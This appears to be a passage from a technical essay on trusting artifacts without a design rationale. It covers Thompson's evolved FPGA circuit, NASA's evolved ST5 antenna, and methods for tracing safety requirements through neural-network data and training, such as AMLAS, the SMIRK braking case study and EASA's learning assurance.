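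## Evolved antennas and circuits as artifacts that nobody designed

Developers can't test a language model for failures that nobody has thought of, so tests alone are a weak reason to trust it. For some simpler artifacts, tests are enough. In 2006, NASA launched three small satellites that carried an antenna made of bent wire. A computer, rather than an engineer, had found the bends through a search modelled on biological evolution. Ten years earlier, the same kind of search had produced an electronic circuit that worked perfectly in the laboratory but stopped working properly when the room got cold. Nobody can give a design rationale for the details of either artifact, so comparing them helps to show when an assessor can do without one.

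### How evolutionary search works

An evolutionary search needs an encoding, which represents each candidate design as a list of numbers or symbols, and a fitness measure, which scores how well a candidate does its job. The computer starts with a population of random candidates and scores each one. It then selects the better candidates as parents and copies them with small random changes, called mutations. Many versions also use crossover, which joins part of one parent's encoding to part of another's. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

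The earlier network with a single weight *w* had to turn the input 2 into the answer 6. Suppose an evolutionary search starts with the candidates 0.3, 1, 2.2 and 4.5. Their squared errors are 29.16, 16, 2.56 and 9, so 2.2 is the best and 4.5 is second. The computer keeps 2.2 unchanged, mutates two copies of it into 1.9 and 2.7, and mutates a copy of 4.5 into 4.3. The best candidate is now 2.7, with an error of 0.36.

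Gradient descent would have calculated which way to change *w*. Evolutionary search needs only the scores, so engineers can use it on a physical device whose behaviour nobody can express as a formula. With either method, people decide what to search through and what to reward, and the procedure determines the details.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Its output had to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of small components, called cells, whose functions and connections a computer can change by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 4,096 cells.

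The task would have been trivial with a clock to time the tones, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100 microseconds, at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 such cells couldn't do the job alone.

Thompson encoded each circuit as a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, which allows about 10⁵⁴² different circuits. Each generation had 50 candidates. To score a candidate, a computer loaded its bits into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. Fitness was essentially the difference between the averages for the two tones. The best candidate passed unchanged into the next generation, and the computer bred 49 new ones, favouring parents with higher scores and mutating an average of 2.7 bits in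 each.

In earlier experiments, Thompson's fitness measure counted only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a 0. Those experiments failed, and he stresses that the score has to reward very small improvements. He also had to adjust the formula so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this change, slight measurement effects gave these useless circuits a score that the search never improved on.

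No circuit in the first generation could do the task. The best circuit of generation 220 mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000. At five seconds per test, that takes about two weeks, consistent with the two to three weeks he reports.

To find the cells that mattered, he then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could at a constant 0 or 1 without affecting the circuit's behaviour, which left 32 cells. Some of these had no connection that could influence the output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed them, and much worse with one of them. Thompson suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields. An engineer tracing such a circuit back from its output would have found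 no purpose for these cells and might well have removed them, like the leftover track-mode line in the braking program.

The circuit also depended on temperature. During the search, the chip's case stayed between 26°C and 36°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated it to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone kept dropping briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone kept jumping to 5 volts. The circuit had no clock, so its timing came from physical properties of the silicon that change with temperature.

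Those properties also vary from place to place. When Thompson loaded the best circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 further generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that the frequencies of oscillators evolved on FPGAs also depended on the particular piece of silicon, as well as on temperature.

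### What later analysis could explain

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to work out how the circuit told the tones apart. Each tone switches the input between high and low, and the input stays high for 500 microseconds at a time with the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds with the 10 kHz tone. They found that the output changed only just after the input fell from high to low, and that the result depended on how long the input had been high. The circuit must therefore have registered the length of each pulse, but it settled into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and they could detect no activity in it until the input fell again.

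They ruled out very short signals circulating unnoticed and heat produced by the chip itself. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the circuit's behaviour. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance, an accidental store of electric charge somewhere in the silicon, slowly charged or discharged during each pulse. They understood well how the rest of the circuit turned this tiny effect into a steady output. They could also explain the cells that seemed unconnected. These cells lie along the paths of a few signals whose timing is critical, and holding the cells' outputs constant changes that timing.

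Although this explanation didn't identify where the timing came from, it was still useful evidence about the circuit's long-term reliability. Each candidate was tested for only five seconds, so a circuit that misbehaved once a month could easily have passed. Simple circuits with feedback can work normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour. But in this circuit, every high half of the input wave returns all the cells to the same state, so Thompson and Layzell judged such long-term faults highly unlikely.

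### Evolving for a range of conditions

Thompson thought that evolution could also produce circuits that work on any chip of a given type. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, each at a different temperature and with varying supply voltages, and score it on its performance across all of them. The chips could run at the same time, so the search would take no longer. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, he proposed a similar approach to broken components, in which engineers would make fault tolerance part of the task that evolution has to solve instead of adding spare parts. He returned to the subject in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

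In 1996, Thompson warned that success wasn't certain because he couldn't expose the circuits to every combination of conditions. Ten chips, ten temperatures and ten voltages make 1,000 combinations. At five seconds each, testing one candidate under all of them would take 83 minutes on a single rig, and the tests would still leave out every chip not yet made. Developers of neural networks face the same difficulty when they choose training data, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they tested eye-disease networks on an unfamiliar type of camera.

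### The Space Technology 5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission used three satellites of about 25 kilograms each to test new technology and measure the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetic field. A contractor designed a conventional antenna for them. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how they evolved an alternative to meet the following requirements.

| Property | Original requirement | After the orbit changed |
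|---|---|---|
| Gain at 40° to 80° from the antenna's axis, in every direction around it | At least 0 dBic | Same |
| Gain within 40° of the axis | None | At least −5 dBic |
| Standing wave ratio when transmitting, at 8,470 MHz | Below 1.2 | Same |
| Standing wave ratio when receiving, at about 7,209 MHz | Below 1.5 | Same |
| Input impedance | 50 ohms | Same |
| Size and mass | Fits a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide, under 165 g | Same |

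Gain is the strength of an antenna's signal in one direction relative to that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. On the dBic scale, 0 means equal power and −5 means about a third of the power. An antenna whose impedance doesn't match its cable's reflects part of the power back. The standing wave ratio, *S*, measures this mismatch, and the reflected share of the power is ((*S* − 1)/(*S* + 1))². A ratio of 1.2 means a loss of 0.8%, and 1.5 means 4%.

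The team encoded each antenna as a set of instructions for building it from wire, such as "go forward 1 centimetre" or "turn 30 degrees about the x-axis". A simulator calculated the gain and the standing wave ratio, and the fitness measure combined them into one score. The team had decided that the antenna would have four identical arms, so evolution only had to shape one. According to SpaceNews, the first design process took the computers about ten hours. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, report that the team also ran a second evolutionary algorithm with a different encoding. The team built the best antenna from each, and both outperformed the contractor's.

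NASA changed the launch vehicle while the first evolved antenna was in flight-qualification testing. The satellites would now fly much closer to the Earth than the planned 35,000 kilometres, and they needed some signal within 40 degrees of the antenna's axis. The four-arm antenna had none along the axis itself because its symmetry made the signals cancel there. It still met every original requirement, but it was unacceptable for the new mission. The Ariane 5 engineers had also reused a part whose suitability depended on the old flight path, but NASA revised the requirements before launch.

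The team switched to a single arm, which avoided the cancellation. It ruled out branches because it had found branching antennas hard to build precisely enough. The satellites spun about 40 times a minute, so the team also added a term to the fitness measure that rewarded even gain all the way round. The new measure treated each angle separately. At 70 degrees from the axis, in the higher frequency band, the required gain was 0 dBic, but the team set a target of 2 dBic, with a weight of 4. A gain of 1.5 dBic was 0.5 short of the target, so the penalty was 0.5 × 4 = 2. Each missing unit below 0 dBic counted three times, so the penalty for a gain of −1 dBic was (2 + 3 × 1) × 4 = 20.

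Building wire antennas by hand introduces small errors. To allow for them, the team randomly altered each candidate in simulation and scored it by its worst result. This resembles Thompson's plan to test circuits on many chips, but was easier to do in simulation.

Within a month of the change, the team had a new antenna. Tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber lined with material that absorbs radio waves, confirmed that it met the requirements. Each satellite needed one antenna on the top and another on the bottom, so the team also measured pairs on a mock-up of the satellite. A pair of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, a mixed pair 80%, and a pair of evolved antennas 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the contractor's. NASA approved the evolved antenna for all three satellites and launched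 them on 22 March 2006. According to Hornby and colleagues, the antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

### Why NASA could accept the antenna

The team could explain why the antenna had one arm and no branches, and why the fitness measure favoured even gain. If an assessor had asked why the third bend had its particular angle, the team could only have replied that this shape scored well. Engineers could link the gain requirement to a term in the fitness measure and to a measurement at Goddard, but not to any one bend, because every bend affects the gain in many directions.

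Four conditions probably explain why this missing rationale did so little harm. First, the specification was short and practically complete. A bent wire can send and receive radio waves, take up space, add weight and break, but little else, so it leaves little room for an unintended function. However, the specification was complete only for a particular orbit, as the change of launch vehicle showed.

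Engineers also trust the physics of radio waves, which is known well enough for a simulator to calculate the signal from a wire of any shape. An assessor therefore has a mechanistic explanation of the antenna, as with the optimised filter coefficients, even though nobody chose its details.

The third condition is that engineers could measure the antenna throughout its range of use. It had to work at two frequencies, and measuring at 5-degree steps, as the team did in its fitness measure, takes fewer than 1,400 directions for each. Physics also limits how much the signal can vary between those directions. As a rule of thumb, it can't change much over an angle smaller than the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. The wavelength is 3.5 centimetres and the antenna is at most 15.24 centimetres wide, so that angle is about 13 degrees. Reflections from the body of the satellite can add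 finer ripples, so there is good reason to measure the antenna on a mock-up as well.

Finally, the antenna has no internal state, so it stores nothing about earlier signals. Engineers can take gain measurements in any order and expect the same results the next day, unless the wire has bent or broken. If the antenna's behaviour depended on what it had transmitted before, they would have to test sequences of signals as well as single ones.

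The conditions can partly substitute for one another. If engineers could measure an artifact's behavior in every possible use, they wouldn't need a simulation, and a trustworthy simulation lets them measure fewer cases. Even an artifact that meets all four conditions might not satisfy a regulator when lives are at stake. Less was at stake with the evolved antenna, because a fault would have weakened the radio link of a mission meant to try out new technology, and NASA also flew a conventional antenna on that mission.

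### Applying the conditions to harder cases

A small neural network that advises pilots, a general-purpose language model, and Thompson's circuit differ widely in how far they meet the same conditions.

| Condition | Thompson's circuit | Small flight-advisory network | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, complete specification | Only after adding limits for temperature, voltage and type of chip | Possible, if experts can define the right advice for every situation | No |
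| Trusted physics for simulation | No | Mostly for the aircraft, less so for the pilots | No |
| Measurable throughout its range of use | For tones and temperatures, but not for future chips | Nearly, if it has few inputs | No |
| No internal state | No, but the input resets it in every cycle | Yes, if its advice depends only on current inputs | No, because earlier text affects later answers |

A manufacturer could still sell Thompson's circuit by testing every copy at every permitted temperature. For most products that would be too much trouble, since a conventional circuit with a clock works. Neural networks have an advantage here because developers can copy weights exactly from one computer to another, and the copies behave alike apart from small rounding differences.

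Suppose the flight-advisory network receives five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and recommends one of five turns. With 100 values for each input, there are 10 billion combinations, which a computer checking a million per second could get through in less than three hours. But the network's advice could still change between two neighbouring combinations, because nothing comparable to the physics of radio waves prevents it. An assessor would therefore also want a mathematical proof that covers the values in between. The network might also receive its own previous recommendation as an input, so that its advice doesn't keep switching from one turn to another. The assessor would then have to examine whole encounters between aircraft, because one piece of bad advice could lead to the next.

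A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 20 tokens. Nobody can test more than a tiny sample, which supports at most a statistical claim about similar inputs. Developers can calculate a model's output exactly by running it, but they have no trusted way to simulate all the people and computer systems it will interact with. They also lack a complete specification. Zhang and colleagues found vague and conflicting principles in OpenAI's specification, for example. A model that can save files or notes also carries information from one task to the next.

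Restricting a language model's use brings back some of the conditions. If a company uses one only to sort letters into five departments, and the model keeps no state between letters, the specification is short. The model could still misread a letter unlike any in the tests, but the worst it could do is send the letter to the wrong department.

### Evolved hardware in safety-critical use

There seems to be no certification guidance specific to evolved hardware, and very little literature on using it where a failure could kill someone. The antenna's approval therefore sets no precedent for an aircraft or a medical device. An assessor would have to apply general electronics standards. In a circuit like Thompson's, the assessor would soon find cells that trace to no requirement but that nobody can safely remove.

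Thompson and Layzell suggested that critical applications could surround a complex evolved circuit with simpler mechanisms that detect errors and return it to a safe state. Engineers could perhaps prove those mechanisms correct, although they would need to know how the circuit is likely to fail. Borg and his co-authors later proposed a safety cage much like this for neural networks in cars. For the tone discriminator, a simple monitor could raise an alarm whenever the output flickers while the tone stays the same. It would have caught the failures that Thompson saw when he heated and cooled the chip, but not an output that was steady and wrong.

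## Tracing requirements to datasets and training decisions

A monitor can limit the harm a network does, but engineers still have to trace the requirement to detect pedestrians. They can't link it to particular weights, so several proposals link it to the developers' choices of data, architecture and training configuration.

### Replacing the low-level requirements

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that the low-level requirements are missing because of the task rather than the network, so more careful engineering would not supply them. If engineers could refine "recognise pedestrians" into requirements precise enough to code from, they would have split the problem into parts they could program themselves. Developers use neural networks where such attempts have failed. In computer vision, networks that learned their own way of breaking down the problem outperformed the results of decades of human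 engineering. The argument doesn't cover every network, though. A team might be able to specify the five-input flight-advisory network completely, and choose a network only because it takes up less memory than a table of 10 billion entries.

Aravantinos and Diehl replace the low-level requirements with whatever the training software needs to produce the network.

| Conventional artifact | Replacement for a neural network |
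|---|---|
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training dataset, network architecture and training configuration |
| Source code | Handwritten code for the architecture, plus the weights |
| Tests of high-level requirements | Validation and test sets, on which some errors are normal |
| Tests of low-level requirements | None |

Some of the resulting traces are easy to keep, such as a record of which dataset version produced which weights. It is harder to link each picture to a requirement and each training decision to a reason. The scheme assumes labelled examples and a fixed dataset, although Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that some developers, such as those of self-driving cars, collect data continuously.

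### The domain coverage model

Suppose the software must recognise obstacles in an urban context. Every picture in the dataset shows a city, so every picture traces to this requirement, and the trace doesn't explain why any particular one was included. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a document called a domain coverage model, which divides "urban" into situations such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each picture traces to a situation, and each situation traces to the requirement. Writing this document can also expose ambiguities, such as whether a motorway within the city limits counts as urban.

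Developers have to decide how finely to divide the domain. A situation is probably too broad to justify any of its pictures if too many trace to it, and probably too narrow for the team to cover if too few do. Aravantinos and Diehl don't define "too many" or "too few", and they accept that a team may have to write the model after collecting some of the data. The number of situations can grow quickly. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A dataset of 100,000 pictures would have an average of about six for each combination, and probably none for many of them.

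The model is most useful for revealing such gaps. An entry for pedestrians away from crossings would have shown, before training, that the tiny network's pictures lacked such pedestrians, but only if somebody had thought to include that entry.

The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the three anonymous reviews with their preprint. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its high-level requirement. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues tested support this objection. All 50 would have had the same traces from requirement to data, so an assessor couldn't have used the traces to identify which copies would do badly on pixelated images. Another reviewer complained that the paper spent only about half a page on each of its main ideas.

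### Tracing each version to its predecessor

Aravantinos and Diehl suggest tracing decisions about the architecture and training configuration. Engineers make most of these by trial and error, so often the only justification they can give for a version is that it did better than the last one. The team therefore chooses a metric and links each new version to its predecessor and the predecessor's score. The record might show that version 8 has one more layer than version 7 and scored 0.93 instead of 0.91. The metric should suit the task. A team might tolerate a network that mistakes cars for pedestrians, but not the reverse. If the team changes the metric, it has to recheck the whole chain of versions.

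The reviewer who criticised the domain coverage model liked this idea, but Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could evade it by delivering only the final version and claiming to have found it by luck at the first attempt. An assessor could insist that the first version come from a catalogue of approved simple networks, but the developer could then leave out every version between that network and the final one. The assessor could also limit the size of each step, for example to one added layer, but this might prevent good designs, because some architectures show their benefits only after developers have added several layers. A full history may also reveal an honest developer's trade secrets.

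Aravantinos and Diehl rely on the history of a network's development because readers can't check the finished network by inspecting it. A developer who tidies that history, as Parnas and Clements recommend for ordinary software, therefore removes evidence. Even a complete history shows only that each change improved the score, not why it did or whether the network is good enough.

### The six stages of AMLAS

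AMLAS, a method from the University of York, makes records of data and training part of a safety case. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into six stages, each ending with an argument template that developers complete with their own evidence.

| Stage | What the developers do | What the argument claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the trained component | The component meets those requirements in its stated environment |
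| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | The measurable requirements preserve the original intent, and the model meets them |
| 3. Data | Specify, generate and check three datasets | The data is sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Learning | Train and compare candidate models, and log the decisions with reasons | The model passes internal tests, and its type, settings and development process were appropriate |
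| 5. Verification | Test the model independently on new data, or prove properties of it mathematically | The model meets each measurable requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the whole system and plan for errors | The system meets its safety requirements and continues to do so in service |

Like DO-178C, the scoping argument assumes that a separate safety process has supplied the right requirements. In the second stage, "identify pedestrians" might become "identify pedestrians with an accuracy of at least 0.93 in a defined area, whatever their pose". Developers can check such figures by asking experts to review them, or by simulating a component that meets them exactly and seeing whether the whole system stays safe. The braking threshold of 1.5 seconds would have failed such a simulation at 30 metres per second.

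The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They are divided into three sets. Developers use one for training and validation and another for internal tests. Independent testers use the third, which should contain realistic situations likely to make the model fail. The developers mustn't see this third set, because they could then adjust the model to pass those particular examples without correcting the general fault.

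Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that when a model fails an internal test, it is hard to know how to change the model. The log or a pattern in the errors may help. If most errors occur in bright sunlight, for example, the team can collect more pictures taken in that light. Mathematical proof also has limits as evidence. An engineer might prove that a network gives the same answer for one picture as long as every pixel value changes by less than 0.06, but would learn little from this about how the network performs in rain.

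The main argument in the overall safety case links each requirement to the verification results. The arguments about data and learning are supplementary, giving more reasons for confidence in the model. Hawkins and colleagues say that data alone can't guarantee that a model will meet its requirements, and ask only that the data make such a model possible. They give data a smaller role than Banks and Ashmore, who treated it as an abstract form of low-level requirements.

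### SMIRK, a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system, and published its software, data and safety case. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. AMLAS required 34 artifacts even for the easy conditions they chose: a rural road on a clear day, a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

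When the radar finds an object less than 4 seconds from collision, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters. If it detects a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. Ordinary code then applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground, before the car brakes.

The first link in the chain, from hazards to a system requirement, is conventional and as strong as it is in ordinary software. A workshop identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can do almost nothing about ghost braking. The system requirement is therefore to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

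The next link is weaker. The conventional requirement to brake below 1.5 seconds applies to every case, but SMIRK's requirements for recognising pedestrians allow errors. For example, the component must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres. The 80-metre range makes sense because a car at 70 kilometres per hour travels about 78 metres in 4 seconds. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues report validating it for SMIRK by experiment, but an experiment can't establish how many missed pedestrians society should accept.

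Another requirement is that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the component must not miss a pedestrian more than once. If it missed 7% of images at random, it would meet this limit in only 0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ = 95.8% of sequences. To reach 99%, it could miss only about 3.3% of images. Misses are likely to occur together because consecutive images are similar. This makes the requirement one of the most demanding, yet the team marked it as unrelated to the data in its table linking requirements to data.

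The same table shows why links to data are less informative than links to low-level requirements. Four requirements concern robustness, including one to recognise pedestrians whatever their size and another to recognise them whatever their upright pose. All four link to the same data requirements, so an engineer checking what was done about size finds the same list as one checking what was done about pose. The data requirements are fairly specific. For instance, the pictures must show crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and the box marking a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. One requirement, that the data contain both positive and negative examples, is included mainly to match earlier work and to pre-empt assessors' questions.

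To meet these requirements, the team simulated eight human figures in 616 scenarios each and five geometric shapes in 20 each. It trained the detector on only three of the figures, all adults. The child and the road worker appear only in the verification data. The final test is more informative because the detector has never seen them, but an engineer who traces the requirement to detect children to the data will find images that had no influence on the weights.

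In the traceability chain, a development log links the data to the weights. The team chose YOLOv5s for its balance of speed and accuracy, kept the default settings for most of the training configuration, and trained for ten passes through the data. It then set the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian at 0.448 to meet the required limit of one false detection per 1,000 images. A higher threshold would cause less ghost braking but more missed pedestrians. The log records the reason for this threshold, as a conventional rationale would, but records only how the weights were produced.

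Engineers from a company that took no part in developing the detector led the tests. They counted a detection as correct if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by at least half of their combined area. In one picture, the detector found the pedestrian but drew a box so small that the overlap was 30%. The engineers counted this as a false detection, although braking would have been right. A pass or fail on a picture therefore doesn't directly show whether the braking decision would be safe.

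The team also tested the complete system in the simulator. The values it chose for position, distance, figure, speeds and direction gave 2,430 combinations with pedestrians. It selected 25 of these so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. Such a selection can miss a fault that depends on three values. For example, none of the 25 scenarios has a child running 25 to 50 metres away, although the verification pictures include running children at such distances. The team added 13 scenarios with geometric shapes and repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK's tests also include nothing comparable to structural coverage for finding an unintended function in the detector.

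The second network, which rejects unfamiliar images, was so unreliable for close objects that the team switched it off for anything less than 10 metres away. Once the network has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object from then on, so a single wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking for a pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues claim that their evidence is sufficient for the trained component in SMIRK, but only within its narrow operating conditions. They warn that using simulated data particularly limits the value of the negative examples. The only non-pedestrian object in the training data was a cylinder, which is a poor substitute for the dogs, bins and signposts on real roads.

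### The missing link to the implementation

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021), a report for the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes reasons to doubt the claims in a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues collected these "defeaters" at workshops with safety experts. One is that engineers can trace a requirement to training data, learning parameters and test cases, but typically not to the lines of code or parts of the trained model that address it. They can therefore show that single examples are covered, but not that the model meets the requirement in general.

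Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that developers can reduce this doubt by tracing more tests to the requirement, or by rewriting it to state more clearly what the system can and can't detect. SMIRK's developers did the latter when they limited its task to upright pedestrians, which excludes anyone sitting or lying on the road. A narrower requirement is easier to support with evidence, but the people who accept the risk and the system's users then need to know about the limit. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such measures may weaken the defeater without removing it.

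### Adapting the rules for cars

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262's software process still applies when a car maker uses machine learning. The standard recommends 83 methods, including ways to verify each design step against the previous one and to test the result. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the standard's four grades of rigour.

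| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| People can interpret the model, but it has no specification | 50% | 52% |
| The model has a specification, but people can't interpret it | 26% | 97% |

A team that writes a good specification can therefore keep nearly all the tests but loses most of the methods that depend on reading the design or code. For tasks such as recognising pedestrians, Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications and new requirements where the standard has gaps.

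In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Car makers are meant to use it with ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating how much charge a battery has left, says that ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the ISO 26262 development cycle but adds a step in which engineers allocate safety requirements to the AI system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers should derive more detailed requirements from several sources, including the range of possible inputs, safety analyses and shortcomings discovered in operation. The requirements, and any traces from them, may therefore have to change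 after the car is on the road.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 shifts attention from the implementation to data and tools, much as Aravantinos and Diehl had proposed. It criticises the specification for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. Without such a conversion, a team may borrow a figure from elsewhere, as SMIRK's developers did with 93%.

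*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in cars, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment (making a model act in line with human values). A car maker that buys a language model from another company may also have no access to the training data or development log, and so be unable to trace requirements to them. Even access might not be enough. Aravantinos and Diehl left open how to trace a network that developers first train for a different purpose, because those early steps have no connection to the final task. Pretraining a language model on general text is one such step.

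## What aviation regulators accept in place of a trace into the network

Aviation has no finished standard for neural networks, but European and American regulators have begun to set out what a manufacturer must show if it can't trace requirements into the weights. Structural coverage also fails for these networks, so the regulators need a substitute for that as well.

### Why structural coverage no longer helps

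The leftover track-mode line in the braking program was discovered because no test ran it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input to a neural network, by contrast, exercises all of its units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in getting such networks approved.

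Tests can achieve full coverage of the tiny pedestrian network with weights 3 and 3 and still miss its fault. The network's entire program is `return 3*x1 + 3*x2 > 4`. One test uses a picture of a pedestrian on a crossing, which scores 6, and a second uses an empty road, which scores 0. The first test alone runs every statement. Together, the tests make the decision come out both true and false, which satisfies even the level A criterion because the decision has only one condition. Both tests pass, yet the network misses every pedestrian away from a crossing. It runs the same multiplications and addition whether its answer is right or wrong, so a coverage tool can't detect the error.

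Engineers could measure something finer, such as whether each unit has output both zero and a positive number during testing. A varied set of pictures would probably produce both results quickly in most units. If one unit never output a positive number, engineers still wouldn't know which requirement or test was missing, because no requirement specifies when that unit should be positive.

### Learning assurance

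The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts learning assurance in place of a trace into the network. It defines this as all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The trained component must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, be robust, and generalise to inputs it wasn't trained on.

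The definition places the errors in the learning process, where people can look for them, instead of in the weights. Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021) quotes the agency as saying, when it first consulted on the idea, that assurance should shift to the data and to the learning and its verification. The agency said the main challenge is to guarantee that training on a sample of data leads to adequate performance on unseen data in operation.

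EASA sets out detailed objectives in a series of concept papers. In the second, issued in March 2024, EASA states that these objectives are not yet definitive guidance, but it can still require a manufacturer to meet them. After receiving a proposal to build a neural network into an aircraft system, it issued a special condition, which is an extra requirement for novel features that existing rules don't cover. That condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the first concept paper. Which objectives apply depends on the type of system and how severe its failure would be.

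### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through the tests to the finished system. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight control software, added a second V for the learning, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps, which for a camera network that detects other aircraft would look like this:

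1. Engineers derive the network's requirements from those of the whole system.
2. They collect and label pictures to suit the requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose metrics, candidate architectures, and the hardware and software for training.
4. They train the candidates and compare them on the validation set.
5. They evaluate the chosen network on the test set and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
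6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted network's accuracy, speed and memory use.
8. Independent reviewers check that the data met the requirements and that the team used it correctly throughout.
9. Engineers verify the whole system against its requirements in the usual way.

The two Vs meet between steps 5 and 6. Developers usually train the network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, which may be small and store weights less precisely. Suppose the network reports another aircraft when its score exceeds 0.5. A picture that scored 0.501 before conversion might score 0.498 afterward, and the network would fail to report the aircraft. EASA therefore requires developers to document each conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the network's behaviour. This step is the most like compiling a program, because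 engineers have the trained network as an exact reference and can compare both versions' scores on any picture.

### Which functions of a trace the objectives restore

Engineers use conventional traces and coverage for several purposes, and EASA's objectives correspond to them roughly as follows.

| Purpose in conventional software | EASA's nearest substitute |
|---|---|
| Find a requirement that nothing implements | Data quality requirements, and checks that the data meets them |
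| Gain confidence about cases nobody tested | Measurable limits on error for new inputs |
| Find an unintended function | Tests of robustness to noise, small changes and abnormal conditions |
| Understand why the software did something | Explainability for developers |
| Find the origin of a fault, or judge a change | A record of how the team produced each version, from raw data to deployed network |

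Checking the data objectives is much like reading a trace forwards. If an engineer finds no pictures of aircraft against a setting sun in the data, the gap is comparable to a requirement with no code. The check is weaker in one respect, because a programmer who adds the missing line knows what it will do, while a team that adds the missing pictures has to retrain the network to find out their effect.

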